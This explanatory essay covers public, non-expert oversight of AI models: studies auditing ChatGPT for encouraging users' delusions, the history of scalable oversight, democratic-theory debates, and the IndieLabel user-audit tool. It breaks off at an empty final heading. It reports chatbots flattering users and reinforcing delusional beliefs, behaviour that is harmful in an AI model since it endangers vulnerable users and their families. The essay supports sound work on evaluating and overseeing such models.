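# Scalable democratic oversight of AI: tools that let non-experts check how models behave

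## What checking a model's behaviour involves

Scalable democratic oversight of AI is the proposal that people outside AI companies, including those with no technical training, should be able to check how AI models behave, using tools that keep up with the number and complexity of the models. The phrase comes from a funding appeal by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded in 2024. Model behaviour means what a model says or does in response to inputs. Developers currently do most of the checking themselves and often report the results in a "system card" when they release a model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, these cards can give little detail on how the company reached its results.

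An evaluation is a repeatable test that gives a model a fixed set of inputs and scores its responses. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. An audit examines a system against a stated question or standard, with evidence that others can inspect, and may include both evaluations and red-teaming.

### One question, from start to finish

In the summer of 2025, newspapers described people who had developed grandiose or conspiratorial beliefs over long conversations with chatbots. Some of these people ended up in hospital or killed themselves. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT encourages users' delusions. Like anyone checking a model, they had to choose a question, obtain access, collect responses, judge them and publish. Getting something changed is a further step that researchers do not control.

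"Encourages delusions" is too vague to test, so Kirgis and colleagues broke it into eight behaviours. The four harmful ones were sycophancy (overt praise of the user), escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice; the four protective ones were pushback, de-escalation, steering towards safer topics and referral to outside help. They described each in a rubric, a written description that is ideally precise enough for different judges to score the behaviour alike. Their rubric counts a reply as reinforcing a delusion if it treats a delusional premise as true or introduces pseudoscience of its own. Anyone who has watched a relative go through a delusional episode can ask whether a model encourages delusions, but turning that question into a rubric normally takes subject knowledge, in this case of mental illness, and some experience of test design. Even specialists find this difficult.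 Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, points out that people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy, and that many such behaviours have no standard of good conduct.

Outsiders can test a commercial model through its consumer app or its API. The app is the website or phone program that the public uses, and it requires only an account. The API is the programming interface for developers, and most evaluators prefer it because a script can send thousands of prompts through it. The same model can behave differently in the app, which may add hidden instructions, content filters and memory of earlier chats. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the same opening prompts through both, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in the app. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and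 the app showed more harmful behaviour than the API. Testing only through the API would therefore have overstated the older model's harmful behaviour in the app and understated the newer one's.

That study covered two chatbots and one subject, but the problem is wider. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through the API and the chatbot app to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using nine standard question sets. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding publicly circulated copies of the app's hidden instructions and varying the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. Companies rarely reveal which exact version of a model answers in the app, so Wang and colleagues could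 measure the gap but not explain it. An amateur testing the app may therefore see behaviour closer to what the public gets than a well-funded programmer using the API.

The next step is to collect transcripts, the full records of conversations. Kirgis and colleagues used fourteen opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, UFOs and apparent mania, and had another AI model, Kimi K2, play the user for twenty turns. They ran each opening on two models, both through the app and by one other route, which produced 56 conversations. For the app conversations, research assistants copied each message across by hand.

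Writing the instructions for a simulated user takes no programming. Those in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) are plain sentences, such as one asking the model to act as a depressed person who keeps cancelling plans and skipping therapy. Checking whether the simulated user resembles a real patient is harder. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two co-authors with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated a sample of the simulated messages for distress and delusional content. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found that simulated users tend not to reproduce the misunderstandings and other friction of conversations with real people, which can make a chatbot look better than it is. They studied conversations about everyday tasks, so the size of the effect for delusional users is unknown.

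Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, avoided simulation. They obtained chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm, cut them into 589 conversation histories, and replayed these to newer models to see how each would have replied. Privacy made this expensive: after software had stripped out names and other identifiers, eight team members went through the text by hand, which was feasible only for stretches of about twenty messages. Yet length matters a great deal. In one comparison, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm in a user voicing suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers put 350 earlier messages in front. (They picked conversations that had already gone wrong, so neither figure says how often this happens in ordinary use.)

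Someone then has to judge the replies. Kirgis and colleagues had two undergraduates read each conversation and rate the strength of each behaviour they saw from 1 to 3. GPT-5 graded the same replies as an AI judge, meaning a language model that scores transcripts against a rubric. The students agreed with each other only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviours, where 1 would be perfect), and each agreed more with the AI judge than with the other student. The main findings held whichever grader the researchers used. In the app, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, which still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. So judging did not require a clinician, though the researchers think more training and fewer overlapping categories would have raised agreement. The AI judge in *DelusionEval* matched human verdicts 77.9%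 of the time.

AI judges are hard to avoid when checking an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps and can use tools such as a browser or a terminal. An agent's transcript records its actions as well as its words. Steinhardt notes in *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* that a single collection in Docent, Transluce's tool for reading transcripts, can contain 400 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

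Publishing results requires statistics and attention to dates. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with results from mid-August on the same fourteen prompts. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. A published result therefore needs at least the date and access route attached, and even then it may describe behaviour the model no longer shows.

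Getting a developer to change a model's behaviour depends more on law, publicity and negotiation than on measurement. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that inside a company, testing leads to fixes, which lead to more testing. Outsiders can publish their findings and try to persuade the company, but no law yet requires developers to submit to outside evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues note that ChatGPT-5 behaved better after lawsuits and months of bad press, and take this as a sign that company policy can change such behaviour. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't show which pressure worked, and their own study came after the improvement.

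### Testing from outside and looking inside

The methods described so far examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Testers can also examine the numbers that the model's artificial neurons produce as it works. One reader of Transluce's founding letter described doing this with the laboratory's public tool. Llama, a model from Meta, had answered that "berry" contains no letter r. The tool showed that neurons associated with Indian cities and currency were active, apparently because "Rs" also abbreviates rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama answered that the word contains two.

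Testing a chatbot from the outside can establish that it flatters a deluded user, and examining its internals might explain why. That examination requires the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces. Developers of "open-weight" models release these, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude keep their main models' weights private, so outsiders can study only those models' inputs and outputs.

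Steinhardt adds training data to the things to examine, and sorts the work by whether the examiner wants to know what happened, what could have happened, or why. Reading the logs of Moore's 18 participants is a way to find out what happened. Searching for new prompts that would make a model endorse a delusion is a way to find out what could have happened, and Transluce trains AI models called investigator agents to do this.

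### Where "scalable oversight" comes from

The term "scalable oversight" is older than Transluce's phrase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Steinhardt co-wrote, used it for a problem in training that had nothing to do with the public. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot. The best measure of its work would be how happy the user is after spending a few hours inspecting the result, but nobody can spend hours on every training run. The trainer relies instead on quick signals, such as visible dirt on the floor, and a robot that learns from those may sweep the mess under a rug or throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers. The research problem was to get good behaviour from a limited amount of careful human judgement, for instance by letting the robot learn when a quick signal reliably predicts the user's judgement after a long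 inspection.

In 2016 the concern was that people lacked the time to judge a model's work, but by 2022 it was that they might lack the ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that could outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. It studied this with "sandwiching", in which researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than the non-experts using it but less than experts. The non-experts work with the model, and experts mark the outcome only at the end. In a simplified version, with an answer key in place of experts, people answered specialised exam questions or had five minutes to answer questions about a long story. When they could consult an unreliable chatbot, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher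 than they did unaided.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants laypeople to check AI, but the experiment was small. Five people worked on each task, and the analysis excluded one person from each group who, unaided, had scored higher than the model. The questions also had known correct answers, unlike the delusion question. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

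In a 2025 talk, Schwettmann extends the term from training to deployment. She argues that even a model trained perfectly to human preferences needs continued measurement after deployment to show how close it is to failing. In her sequence, a checker turns a vague worry into a rubric, finds the situations that trigger the behaviour, and then estimates how likely those situations are in real use. Kirgis and colleagues did not reach the last step, because nobody had checked their simulated user against real conversations.

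### Transluce's letter and its appeal

Transluce's founding letter, which Steinhardt posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 October 2024, sets two requirements for tools that examine AI. They must be scalable, because people cannot read megabytes of neuron activity or try every possible prompt by themselves, so trained AI agents should do much of the work and explain the results. They must also be open, so that outsiders can validate and use them, because companies have a commercial interest in finding their own models safe. Transluce planned to analyse open-weight models in public first, then take the methods to companies and governments once others had vetted them.

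An early comment under the letter pointed out a weakness in the demand for openness. Developers can tune a model to any test they can see, until a good score no longer means much. The commenter preferred evaluation as a service, in which the evaluator at least knows how many attempts a company has made.

The later appeal, "Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI", sought $11 million for the year, $2 million of it through the funding platform Manifund. It argues that even experts struggle to predict what models will do, and that most analysis happens in private at the companies deploying them. It proposes to "use AI to understand AI, in public". Steinhardt's essay argues that bad behaviour is hard to find but comparatively easy to recognise once found, so developers of oversight tools can train small, specialised models to search for it, with automatic scoring as the reward. Good oversight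 would then no longer depend on owning the most powerful AI. However, graders in the delusion studies often disagreed, so bad behaviour may not be so easy to recognise, and Steinhardt concedes in a footnote that easier does not mean trivial.

Transluce proposed to spend roughly 60% of the money on scaling up its existing research, with more engineers and ten times the computing budget. Another 15% would go to testing new models and urgent public concerns such as mental health and child safety, 10% to governance and public accountability, 10% to new lines of research and 5% to overhead. The governance share covers standards, support for other evaluators and advice to governments, but Transluce did not mention lay users in this or any other budget item.

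According to the appeal, failure would probably look like moderate success. For example, people might use the tools without understanding AI much better, or a sound method might fall behind AI development. Both examples concern the tools. The appeal does not discuss the case in which the tools work and the findings become public, but nobody with power over the model acts on them.

### What "democratic" can mean

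The appeal uses "democratic" in its title but never defines it, and the word could mean at least three things. The weakest meaning is that anyone may inspect, because the tools, data and findings are public. Most of Transluce's text supports this reading, and so does Steinhardt's essay. In the essay, "democratization" means that many groups, possibly all made up of specialists, could do leading oversight work without building the systems they examine.

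A stronger claim is that many people take part in the checking, by choosing questions, supplying conversations or judging replies. The delusion studies only partly did this. Undergraduates did the grading and 18 users shared their logs, but researchers chose the questions.

The most demanding version gives the public authority over the outcome. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that democratising AI requires democratic governance, especially for decisions that affect society at large. They count two exercises in gathering public views, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, as first steps. People can take part in such exercises without gaining any authority. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* criticises OpenAI on these grounds, because its experiments with public input remained disconnected from its decisions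 about what to release. Even if ten thousand ChatGPT users graded transcripts for delusion and published every score, OpenAI alone would still decide whether to change the model.

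## The case for public scrutiny and the case against it

Most arguments about "democratising AI" concern who should decide which rules a model follows, or whether anyone should build it at all. OpenAI has this kind of authority over ChatGPT. Checking how a finished model behaves is a smaller job, and some of the arguments on both sides apply less strongly to it than to those decisions.

### Setting the rules and checking the behaviour

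In 2023, Anthropic ran a rule-setting exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe how the company recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for the "constitution" of its chatbot Claude, the written principles that guide its training. Anthropic merged duplicates, reworded some of the results and trained a research model on them. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause to train a model that the public uses. Citizens' assemblies also collect views on what should happen, but their organisers usually pick members by lot, brief them and give them time to deliberate.

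None of this shows how a model behaves. One entry on the participants' list was that an AI should say when it doesn't know something. To find out whether Claude does so, someone has to ask it questions it cannot answer and read the replies. Another entry, that AI should be more convenient, is too vague to test. Conversely, measuring how often a model flatters people doesn't settle how much flattery is acceptable.

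*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points in development at which the public could have a say, including the choice of training data, labels, model design and training objectives. The first is whether to build a system for a given purpose at all. People who check models cannot raise that question by testing, because testing requires a model that already exists.

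### Arguments for letting the public check

The most familiar argument for public scrutiny is that the commercial interest Transluce's letter points to tempts developers to choose gentle tests or hold back bad news, so somebody without a stake should do at least some of the testing. Developers also lose money when newspapers report a chatbot's failures, which gives them a reason to test honestly. Outsiders reading a thin system card can't tell which incentive had more influence on the testing. But the argument only shows that independent checkers are needed, and they could all be professionals in a government agency. Those professionals would need oversight too. Company laws commonly restrict accounting firms from selling other services to the clients they audit, and Cohen and Suzor want similar safeguards for AI auditors.

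Many people share the suspicion behind this argument. In 2024 YouGov polling, most American adults had little or no confidence that technology companies would develop AI responsibly. This distrust is weaker evidence for public scrutiny than support for independent testing would be, and it doesn't show whether people want to do any testing themselves.

A better argument for involving laypeople is that they know things experts don't. Whether a reply does harm often depends on the reader's situation, and people in that situation know some relevant things that no one else does, so experts testing alone will miss faults. The American philosopher John Dewey wrote that the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Studies of user audits offer some evidence that users find faults experts miss. But a user who notices a fault may be wrong about its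 cause or how common it is. The argument therefore supports asking users what to test and how bad a reply is, but doesn't give them a special claim to design the remedy.

The argument from power has a stronger conclusion, that the public is owed a say in how AI companies and the governments that deploy AI use their power. Its first premise is that people subject to a power they cannot easily escape are owed a say in how others use it. Its second is that these companies and governments hold such power. The second premise is truer of some systems than others. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* opens with an American policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support of terrorist groups. According to news reports, the government revoked 1,400 visas in the policy's first month and a half, and it showed the students no evidence. The students had no way to opt out, whereas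 someone who uses ChatGPT can stop.

Ovadya and colleagues argue that the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger when the decision burdens third parties, when the people affected cannot reasonably avoid those burdens, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. A chatbot's tone with a contented adult barely meets these conditions. A chatbot that encourages a delusional user meets all three more fully, because it can harm relatives who never agreed to its terms of service. Even then, people could have "a say" by voting for the legislators who regulate the company, without having a right to inspect the model.

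The last argument is that public scrutiny helps correct errors. Any single test may mislead, as the differences between API and app results showed, and others can find the mistake sooner if they can see the prompts, transcripts and scoring. Testers should therefore publish this evidence. Mass participation isn't necessary, since one competent critic with enough time and money can overturn a bad result. Publication also carries a risk, because a prompt that reliably draws dangerous advice from a model is useful to anyone who wants the advice. Openness can also conflict with public authority. *Democratising AI* (2023) separates four things that companies mean by the phrase (wider use, wider participation in development, shared profits and shared governance) and points out that a public with real control over governance might choose to restrict access. Such a public might also choose to keep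 some test results secret.

### Lippmann's objection and Dewey's reply

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had written propaganda in the First World War, argued against relying on the public in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925). He thought citizens lacked the time and knowledge to judge modern policy competently, and saw distant events only through a press that could manipulate its readers. He concluded that experts should manage the substance of government. The public's smaller role would be to use votes, strikes, boycotts and praise to back officials who uphold a sound rule or sponsor a necessary new one.

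Dewey accepted in his answer, *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), that inquiry is work for experts. He argued that citizens need only be able to judge how the experts' findings bear on their common concerns. But he warned that experts become an oligarchy serving the few if they never hear from the public what it needs. He also thought that particular publics form around particular problems, rather than a single public having an opinion on everything. The relatives of people harmed by chatbots might form one such public.

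The delusion study by Kirgis and colleagues fits Dewey's division of labour quite well, since undergraduates with a rubric could grade the replies though they had not designed the test. Lippmann's point about time is harder to answer, because ChatGPT-5's results on the same prompts reversed within two months and no citizen can follow every version of every model. Tools that search transcripts automatically are meant to save time, but anyone who relies on them is trusting whoever built them.

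The smaller role Lippmann gave the public may also be more useful than it sounds. If lawsuits and bad press pushed OpenAI to improve ChatGPT, the people applying that pressure didn't need to understand how the model worked.

### When explanations create dependence

Dewey's reply requires experts to share their findings in a form that other people can use. Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, argues that the usual explanations of algorithms do not meet this requirement. She examines systems that governments use to make decisions about people and asks who gains power from each kind of explanation.

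A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision. An immigration system might tell an applicant that she would have received a residence permit if she had had more money in the bank. She now knows how to get the permit, but not why the money matters or whether the rule is fair, so she can only comply or give up. In Pamuk's hypothetical example, a child-protection system tells parents to move house or enter psychiatric treatment if they want their child back. This shows the parents how to get their child back, but it also gives the state control over how they live.

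Full transparency gives laypeople too much technical detail and too little help in reading it, so they depend on specialists to select and translate it. Officials often don't understand the systems either, so they hire such specialists from outside, frequently from the firm that built the tool. These unelected specialists then have power over both the officials and the public. Pamuk accepts that disclosure is better than secrecy, but argues that without other checks it mainly increases experts' power.

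Her evidence includes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk that a child referred to a Pennsylvania county's welfare service is being maltreated. The county was unusually open. It published much of its data and methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher observe the screening centre. Academics then reached different conclusions about whether the tool discriminates by race or against the poor, and no public process settled the dispute.

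Pamuk would require officials to give a "system-level justification", explaining why they set up the system, what they told it to optimise, which errors they accept and who gains or loses. She gives the example of the algorithm the British government used to assign A-level grades after it cancelled exams during the pandemic, though she notes that it did not use machine learning. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, with the largest downgrades among good students at big state schools. The system had broken no law, but the government had explained its choices, including its aim of limiting grade inflation, and people could connect those choices to the results. Protests followed, and both the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. Students could also see their own grades, so the explanation may have mattered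 less than Pamuk suggests.

Publishing thousands of chatbot transcripts would be transparency in Pamuk's sense. For justification, the company would have to explain, for example, how much flattery it tolerates to keep users coming back. Her argument applies only partly to companies, because it rests on governments acting in citizens' name. OpenAI does not act in its users' name, so a duty to justify itself to them would have to rest on the argument from power or on a law.

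### Whether existing institutions are enough

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that democracies already have institutions with authority over AI, and that new participatory bodies would overlap with these institutions and use resources in ways that create new injustices. He concludes that reformers should make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. He also argues that broad participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, has moral blind spots of its own and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

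The objection about resources is plausible because unpaid testing favours people with spare time, and Cohen and Suzor report that marginalised groups already do a disproportionate share of the emotional labour of trying to influence technology companies. Public scrutiny also risks bypassing government. A company that convened its own assembly could cite the assembly's verdict to resist a law that elected representatives wanted to pass.

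*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight plausible-looking arguments against democratisation and contends that they rest on misconceptions. It concludes that democratisation may well have drawbacks, but that people should not dismiss it prematurely. In *How to really democratize AI*, Annette Zimmermann answers two common objections. The first is that democracies decide slowly and badly, and she replies that control by corporate boards and technology elites is worse. The second is that most people don't understand AI, and she replies that this fatalism is self-fulfilling, since a passive public leaves power where it is.

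She proposes strengthening the journalists and activists who make technical decisions understandable. She points to German states that use police software from the American company Palantir under names such as HessenData and VeRA, which hide its origin. Exposing such a deal takes reporting skill but no computer science degree. However, her comparison with corporate boards does not answer Himmelreich, who would put the extra effort into better public agencies. A defender of participation has to show that it improves on such agencies.

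Ovadya and colleagues come closer to doing so. They agree that government action is crucial but say it is not enough on its own, because companies have better access to the facts and can act faster than regulators, AI crosses borders, and some governments are undemocratic. But companies also have a financial interest in the outcome, and a process inside a company lasts only as long as the company allows, unless it has found a way to commit itself to keeping the process.

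Himmelreich's overlap objection is much weaker when applied to checking, because an outsider can give a regulator evidence it needs without taking any of its authority. Outside scrutiny and official oversight worked together in the case of Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which wrongly used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. Cohen and Suzor recount how complaints, a social media campaign, a whistleblower, press coverage and class actions exposed the scheme's errors and illegality, alongside an ombudsman's investigation, Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission. Campaigners kept pressing the public bodies to use powers that the campaigners themselves lacked.

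### Who takes part, and who listens

Critics of participation also doubt that the participants can speak for anyone else. If a consultation's authority comes from representing the people affected, its results carry little authority when the participants are unlike the rest of that group. Cohen and Suzor cite evidence of this problem from a study of two online participation platforms, Decide Madrid and vTaiwan, where well-connected citizens exploited the rules and influence tended to stay with the same group of participants. A representative sample is even harder to assemble for a general-purpose chatbot, because the affected public changes as people find new uses for it.

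Having unrepresentative participants matters less for checking than for rule-setting. If one highly unusual user shows that a chatbot recommended stopping a prescribed medicine, the transcript is evidence whoever she is. Whether she is typical matters when testers want to know how often this happens, or whether most people would call it a fault. Who takes part also affects what gets tested. If no participant speaks Somali, faults that appear only in Somali will probably go unnoticed. Organisers of public red-teaming events have to consider this too when deciding whom to invite.

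Even representative participants may have no influence. People tend to accept a decision more readily if they think the public helped to make it. A company can consult the public and then do what it had already planned, so it can gain acceptance without giving up any power. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises proposals that use democratic tools to give AI legitimacy without real accountability, and quotes OpenAI's call for teams to design a democratic process for choosing AI's rules as an example. The interview studies that Cohen and Suzor cite found that commercial laboratories mostly ask the public for quick, narrow input and seldom involve it in deciding what problem to work on. The company also keeps the right to decide which recommendations are feasible.

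That is a good reason to distrust consultations that a company commissions, designs and interprets. It is a weaker objection to independent testing, because the company cannot edit unwelcome findings, though it can ignore them. That protection is lost if the tester had to let the company veto publication in return for access.

### What people need in order to contest a decision

Cohen and Suzor prefer that the public have the power to challenge decisions, which they call contestability, alongside any power to help make them. They argue that contestability requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and access to information that the company does not control.

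Organisation matters because it is hard to see a pattern from a single case. Each of the people who gave their chat logs to Moore and colleagues might have thought the experience was just their own bad luck. Yet most appeal systems handle complaints one at a time, and proposals for reporting faults after a model's release would have the same weakness if nobody could connect the reports. Courts don't reliably solve this problem. Class actions usually need a recognised legal claim and proof that the company caused the harm, and in some countries courts must assess each claimant's damages separately, which can make the case too expensive for lawyers to take.

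Separated powers let someone other than the chief executive examine a decision and stop it, or at least force a public argument about it. OpenAI's non-profit board, which sat above the business, was supposed to provide this check. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in late 2023, investors and staff pressed for his return. He soon got his job back, and most of the board left. Cohen and Suzor criticise the board for not clearly explaining its decision to the people affected, which made it look arbitrary. Separate bodies inside companies are also fragile in other ways. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after changing owners, and Google abandoned an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members. Cohen and Suzor suggest remedies including posts required by statute, protection from arbitrary dismissal and whistleblower laws.

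Some advocates of public scrutiny want lawmakers to give third parties several ways to get information, including taking part in audits and impact assessments. A critic who has only the company's own figures can dispute how the company interprets them, but not the measurements themselves.

Their own examples suggest that these conditions make contestation more reliable but are not strictly necessary. The #freethenipple campaign won small changes to social media rules through petitions, protests and celebrity support, even though the companies had no internal separation of powers. Such success is uneven, though, and companies pay more attention to groups that bring in revenue.

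### Degrees of democracy

The Democracy Levels framework of Ovadya and colleagues rates how much power an authority, such as an AI company, has handed to a democratic process for one type of decision. Their own illustration concerns rules on persuasion by AI. Applied instead to a chatbot that may encourage delusions, the levels could look like this:

| Level | Who holds the power | What it could mean for the chatbot |
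|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone | The company reads outside test results and does as it likes |
| L1 | A public process informs the company, when the company wants it to | A citizens' panel advises on how many harmful replies are tolerable |
| L2 | The process produces a complete decision, which stands unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | The panel sets a limit, and the company can reject it only on published grounds |
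| L3 | The decision binds the company if it is feasible | The company must meet the panel's limit |
| L4 | A condition fixed in advance starts a binding process automatically | A panel convenes before every new release |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run | Public bodies choose which behaviours need limits and when to revise them |

Collective Constitutional AI arguably moved Anthropic from L0 to L1 for the decision it covered. Anthropic could have reached L2 if it had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the participants' rules. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it reviews decisions to remove or keep individual posts, because those rulings bind the company, but only L1 when it advises on policy.

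The Oversight Board also shows why the level alone is a poor measure of democracy, since its designers never meant it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, asking whether participants are representative and informed, whether they deliberate, whether the process resists manipulation, and whether people who did not take part can understand and verify it. They also ask whether the company can really bind itself and whether the public trusts the process. Moving a badly run process to L3 would be risky because it would bind the company to a poor decision.

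By this measure, most independent audits of chatbots leave the company at L0, however many members of the public take part. The level measures only formal power over the decision, not what courts, journalists and legislators can do with published evidence, although the framework includes outside watchdogs among its conditions for trust. A published audit that leaves the company at L0 can therefore give the public more leverage than an L1 consultation whose results stay inside the company.

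## Audit tools for ordinary users

User audits usually begin when someone happens to notice a product behaving oddly. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases in which users went on to investigate. The cases predate today's chatbots, but they show what people can establish without special tools and where they get stuck.

### What users can do without help

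The best-known case began in September 2020, when a researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of a video call with a Black colleague, whose face the video software had failed to recognise. Twitter's preview of the picture showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. Twitter cropped previews around the part of a picture that a neural network predicted people would look at. Madland suspected that the network favoured light skin, so he swapped the two men's positions and posted the picture again, and the preview still showed him.

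Other users then ran their own tests. One put the American politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, since Obama's was blue. A tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. None of this required knowing how a neural network works. Twitter had said it tested the system for bias before using it. After the press reported the users' tests, the company promised to rely less on the network and give users more control over cropping.

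These tests were good at ruling out explanations, but they couldn't show how often the network preferred lighter faces, because users chose their own pictures and probably shared the most striking results. Measuring the rate would have required a large, balanced set of photographs.

Small business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forum and considered other explanations, such as a filter that hid reviews from accounts with no photo and few friends. To tell these explanations apart, they would have needed to compare many businesses that refused advertising with similar ones that bought it. The dispute led to almost 700 lawsuits, none of which succeeded. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of scientific evidence.

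Good evidence did not guarantee attention. Guests on Booking.com who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question found that the site still calculated an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could reproduce this, but guests had no way to talk to each other on the site, so they wrote warnings in their hotel reviews. The press took little notice. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves, which Shen and colleagues think was probably an indirect result of the complaints.

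The same algorithm could draw very different responses at different times. In January 2019, more than a year before the Madland case, a Twitter user pointed out that the cropping network had cropped out the heads of two women in a news picture while keeping those of the two men. Hardly anyone joined in, and nothing changed. Shen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including the prominence of Black Lives Matter in 2020, but leave the question open.

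These 15 cases can't show how reliable users are in general. Shen and colleagues found them through news stories, social media and their own knowledge, so false alarms that got little attention are probably missing. Several of the users were also experts, since "everyday" describes how a user came across the fault and implies little about their training. Latanya Sweeney, who found that Google linked her name to an arrest record, was a professor of government and technology.

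### How IndieLabel predicts a user's opinions

Unaided users therefore could not test at scale, make a proper comparison or reliably reach the developer. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) introduced IndieLabel, a web tool to help them do all three. It lets users audit Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as *The New York Times* and *El País* have used the service to label comments, reject them automatically or send them to a human moderator. Without help, a user would have to label thousands of comments to audit the whole service.

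IndieLabel users rate about 20 comments on a scale from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the tool chooses comments from across the range, with extra ones near the border between toxic and non-toxic. It then predicts how the user would rate all the others.

The predictions use collaborative filtering, which shops and streaming services use to recommend films based on the ratings of people with similar tastes. It needs many people's ratings of the same items. Lam, Gordon and colleagues took these from Perspective's training data, which kept each person's rating separate instead of merging the ratings into a single score per comment.

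Lam, in *indie-label*, the tool's public code, makes the predictions with a routine called SVD from Surprise, an open-source software library for recommender systems. With its standard settings, the routine calculates:

r̂ = μ + b_u + b_i + p_u · q_i

Here r̂ is the predicted rating and μ is the average of all ratings in the data. The user's offset, b_u, is how far above or below average she tends to rate. The comment's offset, b_i, is how much more or less toxic than average people find that comment. The last term captures personal taste. The routine gives each user a list of numbers, p_u, and each comment a list of the same length, q_i, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. It learns the offsets and lists by adjusting them repeatedly until the predictions come close to the actual ratings, with a small penalty on extreme values. The entries in the lists have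 no preset meaning, though one might end up tracking tolerance of swearing.

Suppose the average rating is 1.5 and our user tends to rate 0.2 lower than average. The comment is a friendly use of a slur that its targets have reclaimed, and people generally rate it 0.9 above average. If each list has only two numbers, hers might be (−1.0, 0.5) and the comment's (1.0, 0.2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a taste term of −1.0 + 0.1 = −0.9. Her predicted rating is then 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 1.3, or "slightly toxic". Without the taste term, it would be 2.2, or "moderately toxic".

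IndieLabel compares these predictions with Perspective's ratings. Continuing with invented numbers:

| Comment | Predicted for the user | Perspective | User minus Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly use of a reclaimed slur | 1.3 | 2.8 | −1.5 |
| Veiled insult without rude words | 3.1 | 1.9 | +1.2 |
| Ordinary remark | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

If we ignore the signs, the average gap between Perspective and this user is almost a full point. The signed average is only about −0.2, which makes Perspective look nearly right overall, because it is too strict on one comment and too lenient on another. The code calculates both figures and groups comments by topic, so that opposite errors on different topics don't cancel out.

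The user can pick a topic from a menu or define one with a few keywords. A chart then shows where Perspective agrees and disagrees with her predicted ratings. She looks through individual comments, chooses some as evidence and writes notes explaining her view. The finished report lists each comment with Perspective's score, her own rating and her decision on whether it is toxic.

In most audits, people comment on the model's answers, which serve as the reference. As Lam told Stanford HAI, IndieLabel takes the user as the reference and looks for places where the model departs from her. But the tool has little data about her. The code trains on three-quarters of her ratings and keeps the rest to check the predictions, so 20 ratings leave only 15 for training. Her predicted ratings will therefore probably stay close to how other people rated the same comments, which is a drawback in a tool meant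 to bring out unusual views. Rating more comments can improve the predictions. Her own decisions also correct wrong predictions about the comments she reads, but not about comments the tool never shows her because it wrongly predicted that she agreed with Perspective.

### What 17 non-technical auditors found

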